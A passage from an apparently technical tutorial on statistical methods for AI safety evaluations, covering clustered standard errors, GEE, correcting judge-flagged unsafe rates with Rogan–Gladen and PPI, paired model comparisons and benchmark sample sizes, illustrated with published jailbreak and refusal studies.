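where $Y_c$ is the list of labels in cluster $c$, $\mu_c$ is the list of probabilities that the regression assigns to them, and $D_c$ contains the derivatives of those probabilities with respect to the coefficients. $V_c$ is the covariance matrix that the labels would have if the guess were right. The guess itself is the working correlation. *ClusterBootstrap*, an article on software for clustered data, lists four common choices:

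- independence, with no correlation;
- exchangeable, with the same correlation for every pair;
- autoregressive, with a correlation that fades as measurements lie further apart;
- unstructured, with a separate correlation for each pair of positions.

Prompts from one template have no natural order, so only the first two usually make sense for them.

The guessed working correlation doesn't need to be right. If the regression model for the mean is correct, the estimates still approach the true values, and the sandwich variance, computed from the cluster totals of the new terms, remains valid in large samples. Liang and Zeger add that when the working correlation is wrong, any missing data must be missing completely at random. An automated judge that fails to score harmful answers more often than harmless ones would violate this condition.

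Using the correct working correlation instead of assuming independence can improve precision moderately. In one of Liang and Zeger's calculations, with ten observations per cluster and an exchangeable correlation of 0.7, assuming independence was 99% as efficient. When cluster sizes varied evenly from one to eight, this fell to 82%, which makes the standard error about 10% larger. A badly chosen working correlation can lose much more precision. If the analyst assumes that only neighbouring observations are correlated when all pairs are, efficiency in the ten-observation case drops to 23%.

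### Why a safety rate should use working independence

For a plain rate, the working correlation can change the estimate itself. With an exchangeable correlation $\rho$ and no features in the regression, the equation gives cluster $c$ a weight proportional to

$$\frac{m_c}{1+(m_c-1)\rho},$$

where $m_c$ is its number of items. If $\rho=0$, the weight is $m_c$ and every item counts equally. If $\rho=1$, every cluster counts equally. For the earlier benchmark with templates of 80, 10 and 10 prompts and failure rates of 5%, 50% and 60%, these two extremes give 15% and 38.3%. A working correlation of 0.1 gives 32.0%.

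The usual guarantee for GEE doesn't apply here because the regression model requires the expected rate to be the same for templates of every size, and it isn't. An evaluator who wants the share of failures among all prompts should choose working independence, which keeps the ordinary rate and corrects only its standard error. If the clusters are of equal size, the choice doesn't affect the rate.

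Working correlations are more useful in regressions that relate refusals to features of the prompts. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) used GEE for this kind of regression. The study started with requests for disallowed material, such as malware, that reliably triggered refusals, and varied the wording to see when the model began to comply. For GPT-4o, it collected 1,625 runs from 65 base prompts, an average of 25 per prompt. It used robust standard errors clustered by base prompt so that a few fragile prompts could not dominate the results. With exactly 25 runs per base prompt, ignoring the clusters could make the standard error of the overall compliance rate up to five times too small.

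### Several responses to one prompt

When evaluators sample several responses to each prompt and the prompts are otherwise unrelated, each prompt is a cluster. Suppose there are $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each, and let $\bar s_i$ be the average label for prompt $i$. The total of its residuals is $K(\bar s_i-\hat p)$, and the number of responses is $nK$, so the clustered variance is

$$\frac{1}{(nK)^2}\sum_i K^2(\bar s_i-\hat p)^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i(\bar s_i-\hat p)^2.$$

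$K$ cancels, and the right-hand side is the ordinary variance of a mean, computed from one average per prompt. An evaluator can therefore average each prompt's responses and then calculate the usual standard error over prompts, as Miller recommends.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) follows the same principle. The study sampled eight responses to each of 200 harmful prompts and averaged the labels within prompts, then across prompts. To compute intervals, it resampled whole prompts with all eight responses. The rate of unsafe responses from one small reasoning model fell from 15.4% to 9.9% after extra safety training, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 7.6 points for the reduction. Treating all 1,600 responses as independent would give the 15.4% rate a standard error of 0.9 points. If the eight responses to each prompt always agreed,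 the correct standard error would be 2.6 points.

A judge's repeated verdicts on the same item should also be clustered. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked each judge for eight verdicts on the same record of an agent's actions, three with identical instructions and five with reworded ones. They kept each record's verdicts together when they computed confidence intervals.

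The shortcut of averaging within each prompt first is exact only if every prompt has the same number of scored responses. Suppose half of the prompts have eight scored responses each, 10% of them unsafe, and the other half have four each, 40% of them unsafe. The average over prompts is 25%, but 20% of all responses are unsafe. The ordinary standard error over prompt averages applies to the 25% figure. The standard error for the 20% figure requires the general formula, with residuals measured from 20% and summed within each prompt, and $n$ equal to the total number of responses.

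Unequal counts per prompt are likely when models fail to finish their answers. In a separate test with one response per prompt, Latif and colleagues found that the same reasoning model produced a final answer for only 63.8% of the prompts in one benchmark. When they judged only final answers, they averaged over the available ones within each prompt, which gives every prompt equal weight.

### A study with five seeds per prompt

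Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (May 2026) studied how attack success rates change with random variation in the attack, the model and the judge. They recommend reporting confidence intervals, and they compute their own as Wilson intervals, counting every combination of a prompt and a random seed as a separate trial. With 1,000 prompts and 5 seeds, they set $n=5{,}000$.

If the rate is meant to cover new prompts, this $n$ is too large unless the five outcomes for a prompt are uncorrelated. The clustered variance is at most five times the binomial variance based on 5,000 trials, because the square of a sum of five numbers is at most five times the sum of their squares. The standard error is therefore at most $\sqrt5$, or 2.24, times as large. It reaches this limit when, for each prompt, all five seeds give the same outcome, since the study then provides no more information than one trial on each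 of the 1,000 prompts.

For an attack success rate of 80%, the Wilson interval runs from 78.9% to 81.1% with $n=5{,}000$ and from 77.4% to 82.4% with $n=1{,}000$. If the prompts are unrelated to each other and results for the same prompt are positively correlated across seeds, the correct interval is wider than the first and narrower than the second.

It comes closer to the wider one the more often the seeds agree. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the intraclass correlation is one third and the standard error based on 5,000 trials should be 1.53 times as large. The factor was about two for the repeated runs in Zhou and colleagues' programming test, which is much closer to the limit. Attack seeds may agree less often than those runs did, because each seed starts a new search for a working jailbreak.

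The study's discussion of seeds also mentions a ten-prompt evaluation set. With five seeds, that set gives only 50 trials, so an interval based on 5,000 trials would be far too narrow for those results even if every trial were independent.

### Prompts that belong to a family

Clustering by prompt is enough only if the prompts are independent. When prompts share a template, the template's difficulty can correlate responses to different prompts, so the variance estimate must include the products of their residuals. The evaluator therefore has to sum the residuals of every response in a template before squaring.

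Take $C$ templates with $m$ prompts each and $K$ responses to each prompt. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between templates, $\tau^2$ the variance between prompts from the same template, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ the average variance between responses to the same prompt. The variance of the rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{C}+\frac{\tau^2}{Cm}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{CmK}.$$

Clustering by prompt gets the last two terms right but divides $\sigma_b^2$ by $Cm$, the number of prompts, instead of $C$, the number of templates, as if each of the 200 prompts came from a separate template.

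Suppose an evaluator samples five responses to each of the 200 prompts in the worked example and the model behaves the same way every time. The rate is still 12%, but the standard error depends on what the evaluator treats as independent:

| Treated as independent | Number | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,000 | 1.0 points | 10.0–14.0% |
| Prompts | 200 | 2.3 points | 7.5–16.5% |
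| Templates | 20 | 5.5 points | 1.3–22.7% |

Averaging the five responses fixes only the smaller of the two problems. If the rate is meant to cover new templates, only the standard error in the last row is correct.

An evaluator who clusters by template needs no separate correction for repeated responses. Any two responses to the same prompt also share a template, so the template's squared total already includes the product for that pair. If every prompt has the same number of responses, averaging the responses to each prompt and then clustering the averages by template gives exactly the same result as clustering the individual responses.

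The same reasoning applies to families of translated or reworded prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, computes its intervals for attack success and over-refusal by resampling whole families of prompts that share a source. The limit of $\sqrt5$ in the five-seed study holds only if the 1,000 prompts are unrelated. If they were 100 requests in ten versions each, each cluster would contain 50 trials, and the standard error could be too small by a factor of up to $\sqrt{50}$, or about seven.

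## Rates built from several estimates: judge errors and model comparisons

The standard errors so far assume that the judge's labels are correct. A rate corrected for the judge's mistakes depends on estimates of the judge's error rates, and a comparison of two models depends on two estimated rates. To get standard errors for both, the evaluator stacks the estimating equations, one for each unknown, solves them together, and takes the variance of the quantity of interest from the joint sandwich variance.

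### How uncertainty passes from one estimate to the next

Let $\eta$ stand for the preliminary unknowns and $\theta$ for the quantity of interest. The equation for $\eta$ contains only $\eta$, while the equation for $\theta$ contains both:

$$\sum_i\psi_\eta(Y_i,\hat\eta)=0,\qquad \sum_i\psi_\theta(Y_i,\hat\eta,\hat\theta)=0.$$

The matrix $A$ still holds the average slopes of the equations, but it now has four blocks:

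$$A=\begin{pmatrix}A_{\eta\eta}&0\\ A_{\theta\eta}&A_{\theta\theta}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top right block is zero because $\theta$ does not appear in the equation for $\eta$. Let $\bar\psi_\eta$ and $\bar\psi_\theta$ be the averages of the terms at the true values. The same Taylor expansion as for a single equation gives

$$\hat\theta-\theta\approx A_{\theta\theta}^{-1}\big[\bar\psi_\theta-A_{\theta\eta}A_{\eta\eta}^{-1}\bar\psi_\eta\big].$$

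The factor $A_{\eta\eta}^{-1}\bar\psi_\eta$ is the error in $\hat\eta$, and the off-diagonal block $A_{\theta\eta}$ determines how much that error affects $\hat\theta$. If the block is zero, the evaluator can treat $\hat\eta$ as known. Otherwise, a standard error for $\hat\theta$ that ignores the uncertainty in $\hat\eta$ is generally wrong.

The delta method is the special case in which $\theta$ is simply a function of the preliminary unknowns, $\theta=g(\eta)$. Then $\psi_\theta=g(\eta)-\theta$, so $A_{\theta\theta}=1$, $A_{\theta\eta}$ is minus the gradient of $g$, and $\bar\psi_\theta=0$. With $V$ for the sandwich variance of $\hat\eta$, the result is

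$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\nabla g^{T}\,V\,\nabla g.$$

Kumarappan and Mujoo's average of two attack success rates is a simple example. The derivative of the average with respect to each rate is one half, so its variance is a quarter of the sum of the two binomial variances, which gives the standard error of 0.83 points calculated earlier. When the preliminary estimates share data, $V$ must also include their covariances. Stacking the equations includes these automatically, because $B$ contains the products of terms from different equations.

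### Correcting a rate for judge errors

Suppose a judge flags the responses it considers unsafe. Let $\theta$ be the true unsafe rate, as human reviewers would label the responses, and $p$ the rate at which the judge flags them. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of safe responses that it leaves unflagged. Flags come from both kinds of response, so

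$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. The denominator, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags safe and unsafe responses at the same rate.

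Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 test responses. On a human-labeled calibration set, it flags 85 of 100 unsafe responses and 6 of 200 safe ones. Then $p=0.10$, $q_1=0.85$, $q_0=0.97$ and $J=0.82$, and the corrected unsafe rate is 8.5%, or about 85 of the 1,000 responses. This correction implies that about 27 of the 100 flags are false alarms and that the judge missed about 13 unsafe responses.

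For the stack, let $F$ be 1 if the judge flags a response, $Z$ be 1 if the human label is unsafe, and $T$ be 1 for a test response and 0 for a calibration case. The four equations have the terms

$$\begin{aligned}
\psi_1&=T(F-p),\\
\psi_2&=(1-T)\,Z\,(F-q_1),\\
\psi_3&=(1-T)(1-Z)(1-F-q_0),\\
\psi_4&=p+q_0-1-\theta(q_0+q_1-1).
\end{aligned}$$

Let $n$, $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of test responses, unsafe calibration cases and safe calibration cases, with $N$ for their total. With the unknowns in the order $p$, $q_1$, $q_0$, $\theta$,

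$$A=\begin{pmatrix}n/N&0&0&0\\0&n_1/N&0&0\\0&0&n_0/N&0\\-1&\theta&-(1-\theta)&J\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first three entries of the bottom row carry the uncertainty forward. If all observations are independent, $B$ is diagonal, because each observation contributes to only one of the first three equations and the fourth contains no data. Multiplying out the sandwich gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{n_1}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{n_0}\right].$$

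Lee and colleagues reach the same formula by the delta method. In the example, the three parts are:

| Source of uncertainty | Observations | Variance, in squared points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 1,000 test responses | 1.34 | 41% |
| Sensitivity | 100 unsafe calibration cases | 0.14 | 4% |
| Specificity | 200 safe calibration cases | 1.81 | 55% |

The total is 3.29, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% interval of 5.0% to 12.1%. An evaluator who treated the judge's error rates as known would keep only the 1.34 and report a standard error of 1.2 points.

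Specificity contributes the most because safe responses outnumber unsafe ones by about eleven to one, so a small change in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. The specificity estimate also depends on only six false alarms. With three, the corrected rate would be 10.2%, and with nine it would be 6.8%. Even an unlimited number of test responses would leave a standard error of 1.4 points.

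The evaluator can also change the mix of calibration cases. Lee and colleagues show that, for a fairly accurate judge, the best ratio of safe to unsafe cases is about

$$\frac{n_0}{n_1}\approx\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}.$$

They suggest first labelling about ten cases of each kind to get rough values of $q_0$ and $q_1$. Here the ratio of safe to unsafe cases is about 4, or 240 safe and 60 unsafe out of 300. That lowers the standard error only from 1.81 to 1.75 points, but the evaluator also needs 40 fewer unsafe responses, which are scarce.

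### When test and calibration responses share templates

The formula for the corrected rate treats every response as independent. To allow for clustering, we sum the whole vector of four terms within each cluster before multiplying it by its transpose. For the corrected rate, this amounts to calculating one number for each cluster $c$,

$$L_c=\frac1J\left[\frac1n\sum_{\text{test}}(F-\hat p)-\frac{\hat\theta}{n_1}\sum_{\text{unsafe}}(F-\hat q_1)+\frac{1-\hat\theta}{n_0}\sum_{\text{safe}}(1-F-\hat q_0)\right],$$

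where the sums run over the responses in that cluster. The variance of $\hat\theta$ is then $\sum_cL_c^2$. If the clusters are templates, a template's test responses and calibration cases must carry the same cluster label.

Clustering usually makes $\hat p$, $\hat q_1$ and $\hat q_0$ less precise, but their errors can also cancel. If the judge often flags harmless responses to a template, that template raises the flagged rate on the test set. If the same template is in the calibration set, it also lowers the estimated specificity, so the correction subtracts more false alarms.

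Suppose the 1,000 test responses come from 100 templates, ten from each. The judge's false-alarm rate varies between templates, with an intraclass correlation of 0.2 among safe responses, and the true unsafe rate varies independently, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. If the 200 safe calibration cases come from 100 other templates, two from each, the standard error is 2.2 points instead of 1.8. If they come from the same templates as the test responses, it is 1.9. Both figures treat the 100 unsafe calibration cases as independent. An evaluator who clustered the two sets separately and added the variances would report 2.2 in both cases. Sharing templates could also increase the standard error, if the judge raises the most false alarms on templates that get the fewest flags overall.

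### Coverage in simulations and on real votes

Lee and colleagues tested their interval with a simulated judge that had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They varied the true rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. At each value they drew 1,000 test items and 200 calibration cases, half from each class, and repeated this 10,000 times. Coverage was close to 95% throughout. An interval computed from the raw judge labels had coverage near zero at most true rates.

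The exceptions for the raw labels lie around a true rate of 75%, where this judge's false alarms and misses balance. For any judge, they balance at a true rate of $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$. For the judge in the worked example that rate is 16.7%, so its raw flagged rate overstates any unsafe rate below that, which probably includes most safety rates.

Their interval adjusts the plain one slightly by adding about two imaginary flagged and two imaginary unflagged responses to the test set, and one correct and one wrong verdict to each calibration group. These additions improve coverage in small samples. In the worked example, the adjusted interval is 4.5% to 12.0%.

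The same researchers also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They estimated how often each of six models won against a random opponent, and split the human-labelled comparisons 100 times into 90% for testing and 10% for calibration. Coverage ranged from 95% to 99%. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality. The theory and the simulations assume independent items, so these results don't establish coverage for a benchmark built from templates.

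### Better uses for the same human labels

If human labels are available, an evaluator could also drop the judge and compute the unsafe rate from the labels alone. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is another way to combine human labels with the judge's. It takes the judge's flagged rate on the test set and adds the average of $Z-F$, the human label minus the judge's, over the labelled responses. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human-labelled rate and adds a chosen fraction of the difference between the judge's flagged rates on the two sets (test minus labelled).

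Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods for the case in which the labelled responses are a random sample from the same population as the test set. They prove that PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. For yes/no labels, PPI++ with the best fraction has the smallest variance that any standard estimator can reach. With the judge from the worked example, 1,000 test responses and 300 randomly chosen human labels, their formulas give:

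| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.6 points |
| PPI | 1.5 points |
| PPI++ | 1.2 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise here than using the human labels alone, and it would need about 2,000 test responses to match their precision. Lee and colleagues make the same comparison for an unlimited test set. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

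The gap is larger for weak judges because the variance of the correction is divided by $J^2$. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also analysed Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair and two judges whose values of $J$ were between 0.14 and 0.46. With 10% of the votes used as labels, the 90% Rogan–Gladen intervals had an average width of 0.76 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. They always contained the true value because they covered most of the scale. PPI++ intervals had widths of 0.27 to 0.30 and roughly the right coverage. By the binomial formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give a width of about 0.25, so the judges added no visible precision.

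PPI loses its advantage if the labelled responses are not a random sample. Evaluators often collect extra unsafe cases for calibration, as in the worked example, where 100 of the 300 calibration cases are unsafe. The judge flags 91 of the 300, so unweighted PPI adds 3 points to the flagged rate and gives 13.0% instead of 8.5%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid when the share of unsafe cases differs between the calibration and test sets, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Random labelling is better for a single model, but an evaluator with an existing, deliberately balanced calibration set may need the Rogan–Gladen correction.

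### A judge that flags nothing

If the judge flags none of the test responses, the corrected rate is $(q_0-1)/J$, which is zero or negative. For the judge in the worked example, it is −3.7%. Software usually replaces a negative rate with zero, which hides the failure. If the judge also raised no false alarms during calibration, the estimate and its standard error are both zero.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe such a case in a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. No correction of the gate's rate could have recovered these defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected faults in 125, but the gate did not use the notes. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke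 a fixed check, so the judge's ability to detect faults was not the main problem.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an observed rate of zero places no bound on the true rate without independent human data. This is right when the judge's sensitivity is unknown, but zero flags are informative if calibration has shown that the judge catches this kind of failure. With a sensitivity of 85%, a true unsafe rate of 1% would produce an average of at least 8.5 flags per 1,000 responses. Zero flags would then be strong evidence against a rate that high, if the responses are independent.

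### Two models on the same items

Evaluators usually give competing models the same prompts. Let $X_i$ and $Y_i$ be the labels of an old and a new model on item $i$, with 1 for a harmful answer. The stack has two equations, with the terms $X-p_X$ and $Y-p_Y$. Neither equation contains the other model's rate, so $A$ is the identity matrix and the models are connected only through $B$:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}\operatorname{Var}(X)&\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)\\ \operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)&\operatorname{Var}(Y)\end{pmatrix}.$$

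By the delta method, the difference between the rates has the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_X-\hat p_Y)\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)}{n}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)}{n}.$$

Pairing means computing the difference $d_i=X_i-Y_i$ for each item and taking the standard error of the mean difference. This reduces the standard error when the models tend to fail on the same items. If both labels have the same variance and a correlation of $r$, the variance of the difference is $1-r$ times what it would be if the labels were independent. Pairing therefore changes nothing when $r$ is zero and gives a larger standard error when $r$ is negative, though the paired standard error is still the correct one.

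Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 60 of 1,000 prompts and the new one to 42 of the same 1,000. Both models fail on 32 prompts, only the old one on 28, and only the new one on 10. The difference in failure rates is 1.8 percentage points. Treating the two rates as independent gives a standard error of 0.98 points and a 95% interval from −0.1 to 3.7. The paired standard error is 0.61 points, and its interval runs from 0.6 to 3.0, which excludes zero. An evaluator can't calculate the paired standard error from the two published rates alone, because it also depends on how many prompts both models fail.

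Latif and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study how reasoning affects safety. They ran Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same harmful prompts with the "thinking" mode on and off. Among prompts with a final answer in both modes, thinking raised the rate of unsafe answers by 6.2 points in the smallest model, and by 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 points in successively larger ones. The differences were significant in paired tests at all sizes except the largest. Restricting the comparison to complete pairs can change the estimate. In the smallest model, the difference was 5.7 points instead of 6.2 when each mode's rate used all its recorded answers.

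When items come in clusters, we sum the differences within each cluster before squaring:

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat p_X-\hat p_Y)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i}(d_{ic}-\bar d)\Big)^2.$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean difference over all items. Difficulty shared by both models cancels, so templates add to this variance mainly when they are hard for only one model. Suppose the 1,000 prompts come from 100 templates of ten. The 28 prompts on which only the old model fails fall into four templates, seven in each, and the 10 on which only the new model fails fall into ten other templates, one in each. The clustered standard error is then 1.4 points, more than twice the paired standard error, and the interval runs from −1.0 to 4.6. Most of the apparent improvement comes from four templates, and a new set of templates might not include any like them.

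### The top two models on DiagnosticIQ

De Silva and colleagues used two paired tests to compare the two best models on *DiagnosticIQ*, the benchmark with about 44 maintenance questions per expert rule. A test that treated all 5,180 questions as independent gave a p-value of 0.15. A paired t-test on the models' per-rule accuracies across 116 rules gave $t=0.66$ and a p-value of 0.51. Neither result is significant, but the question-level test makes the evidence for a difference look much stronger than it is.

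The published scores indicate that the two models are Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 77.4% and 76.6% of the questions correctly. Their average accuracies per rule differ by 0.86 points. Dividing this difference by the $t$ statistic gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, while the question-level p-value implies one of about 0.56 points. The squared ratio of these standard errors is a design effect of roughly 5, compared with about 10 for the accuracy of a single model. The design effect is smaller for the difference because some of the variation between rules affects both models and cancels.

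Pairing cut the standard error of the difference by more than half. If the evaluator treats the two models as independent, the intervals for their rule-level accuracies imply a standard error of about 2.8 points. The paired interval still runs from about −1.7 to 3.4 points, so the data are consistent with a small advantage for either model. No pair among the four closest models differed significantly at the rule level.

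### One calibration set for two models

A comparison can also use judge-corrected rates. If the judge has the same error rates for both models, one calibration set is enough. The specificity in the numerator then cancels, and the difference between the corrected rates is $(\hat p_X-\hat p_Y)/\hat J$. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives its paired variance, which in the notation used here is

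$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F_X-F_Y)}{nJ^2}+\frac{(p_X-p_Y)^2}{J^4}\left[\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{n_0}+\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{n_1}\right].$$

Here $F_X$ and $F_Y$ are the judge's flags for the two models on the same item, and $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the flagged rates. If the judge from the worked example flags 10% of one model's responses and 6% of the other's, the corrected difference is 4.9 points. Calibration contributes 0.2 points to the standard error of this difference, and the test responses contribute 1.5 points if the two models' flags are uncorrelated. Specificity, which dominated the uncertainty in the single rate, adds almost no uncertainty to the difference.

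But this comparison assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models, and the standard error doesn't include the bias that arises if that is false. Suppose two models both have a true unsafe rate of 8.5%, and the evaluator calibrates the judge only on the first. The second model adds long warnings to its safe answers, which lower the judge's specificity from 0.97 to 0.94. Its corrected rate is then 11.9%, a spurious difference of 3.3 points that further testing would not remove. The bias is $[\theta\,\Delta q_1-(1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0]/J$, where $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the second model minus the calibrated values. At low unsafe rates, a change in specificity biases the corrected rate far more than an equal change in sensitivity.

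Fiedler found an extreme case on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a capability benchmark. The judges assessed the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without seeing their final answers. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of that difference were:

| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
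| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction moved an already wrong estimate further from the true value, yet its interval was far from zero. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. With the same total number of labels, the PPI++ estimate had the correct sign, though its interval narrowly missed the true value.

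Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, and the difference between the two values, before anyone relies on a shared calibration set. This check needs labels for both models, which removes much of the saving from sharing. It can also miss a problem. On the maths questions, the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points and the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, but the shared correction still gave a difference of −8.9 points, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. PPI++ does not avoid this problem, because it reduces to the Rogan–Gladen correction if the evaluator calibrates it on one model and applies it to another. For a safety comparison, labelling a random sample of each model's responses seems well worth the effort.

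### How many prompts a comparison needs

The standard error of a difference also determines how large a benchmark has to be. Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in the harmful-answer rate from $p_X$ to $p_Y$, testing each model on its own set of $n$ independent prompts. The required number of prompts per model is

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_X(1-p_X)+p_Y(1-p_Y)\big]}{(p_X-p_Y)^2}.$$

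For a one-sided test at the 5% level, $z_\alpha=1.645$. For 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, $z_\beta=0.842$. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. The largest of the eight evaluation suites in that review has 2,100 items, which gives the one-sided test 59.3% power to detect this fall.

Clustering multiplies the requirement by the design effect. With the earlier illustrative correlation of 0.1 within templates, the numbers per model are:

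| Prompts per template | Design effect | Prompts needed | Templates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3,679 | 3,679 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 6,990 | 699 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 12,509 | 500 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed the earlier limit of $C/\rho$, so the developer needs at least 368 templates per model, however many prompts each template produces. A benchmark with 100 templates could not reach 80% power by adding prompts.

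Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed if the models tend to fail on the same ones. The bracket in the formula becomes the variance of the paired difference. If half of the new model's failures are also failures of the old one, about 2,470 independent prompts are enough. If all of the new model's failures are shared, about 1,230 are enough, but the models would then disagree on only about six prompts, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable. In a clustered benchmark, the developer should multiply these figures by the design effect of the paired differences, which can be quite different from the design effect of either rate.

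All these sample sizes assume perfect labels. The judge from the worked example would flag 3.82% of responses when the true rate is 1% and 3.41% when it is 0.5%, with mostly false alarms in both cases. Because the difference between the flag rates is smaller and their variance is larger, detecting it takes about 25,600 independent prompts per model in the unpaired design, seven times as many as with perfect labels, even if the judge has the same error rates for both models.

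## Choosing the grouping, and items that belong to several groups

The clustered sandwich estimator needs one cluster label per response, and most benchmarks have several possible labels. Responses belong to prompts, prompts to templates, templates to scenarios, and scenarios to policy categories. Evaluators often also send the same prompts to many models. Each choice of label gives a different standard error for the same rate.

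### Groups inside larger groups

Groupings are nested if every smaller group lies wholly inside a larger one. In that case, *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2008) recommends clustering at the highest level, and the lower levels then need no separate correction. For example, if a benchmark collects repeated responses to prompts that share a template, clustering by template also accounts for correlation among responses to the same prompt.

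Abadie and colleagues' argument about sampling implies that the evaluator doesn't need to cluster above the highest level the developer sampled. If the benchmark covers every policy category but only a sample of the possible scenarios, the right cluster is the scenario. When every category contributes a fixed number of scenarios (at least two), the evaluator can also subtract the average scenario total in each category from the total of each scenario in it. This correctly keeps differences between categories out of the standard error.

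Clustering at a higher level than necessary reduces precision. *Cluster-Robust Inference* shows that the coarse and fine variance estimates differ only by products of residuals from different fine clusters inside the same coarse one. If those fine clusters are independent, the products average zero, but the coarse formula still includes them, which adds noise. Suppose 100 templates fall into 10 scenarios and the scenarios add no correlation. Both formulas are then roughly right on average, but with roughly normal cluster totals, the standard error is typically off by about 24% when computed from 10 scenario totals and 7% when computed from 100 template totals. The critical value of the $t$ distribution also rises from 1.98 to 2.26, which makes the interval about 14% wider.

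Clustering at too fine a level is a worse mistake than clustering at too coarse a level. It leaves out the products of scores for correlated items in different clusters, and these don't average out. *Cluster-Robust Inference* describes simulations in which this made false positives more frequent as the sample grew and the number of clusters stayed the same. Clustering at too coarse a level also produced some false positives and reduced power, mainly when there were few clusters.

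Economists commonly use two rules of thumb. One is to cluster at the coarsest feasible level, but with few clusters the standard error is then often too small. The other is to compute the standard error at every level and report the largest, which is safer but tends to give intervals that are too wide. An evaluator can also test whether the products between templates in the same scenario add up to more than chance would produce. *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023) covers this problem for regressions. But a test with little power will often miss real dependence, so an evaluator who clusters by template whenever the result is not significant will sometimes report a standard error that is too small. For a benchmark, it seems better to choose the level based on how the developer wrote the prompts, before looking at any results.

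### One odds ratio with two intervals

*RefusalBench* shows how much the choice of grouping can matter. In May 2026 it tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design, running each prompt five times per model, and collected 13,389 scored responses. The prompts form 47 matched triples. The prompts in each triple set the same kind of task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but the target differs. It is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from a dangerous pathogen in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism in the dual-use version. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

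The main regression uses 12,684 responses from 18 models, four of them from Anthropic. It estimates an odds ratio of 21.0, meaning that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, given the same risk tier and type of task. The estimate comes with two 95% intervals:

| Cluster | Number of clusters | 95% interval | Standard error of the log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
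| Prompt | 141 | 14.6–30.3 | 0.19 |
| Model | 18 | 5.7–77.6 | 0.67 |

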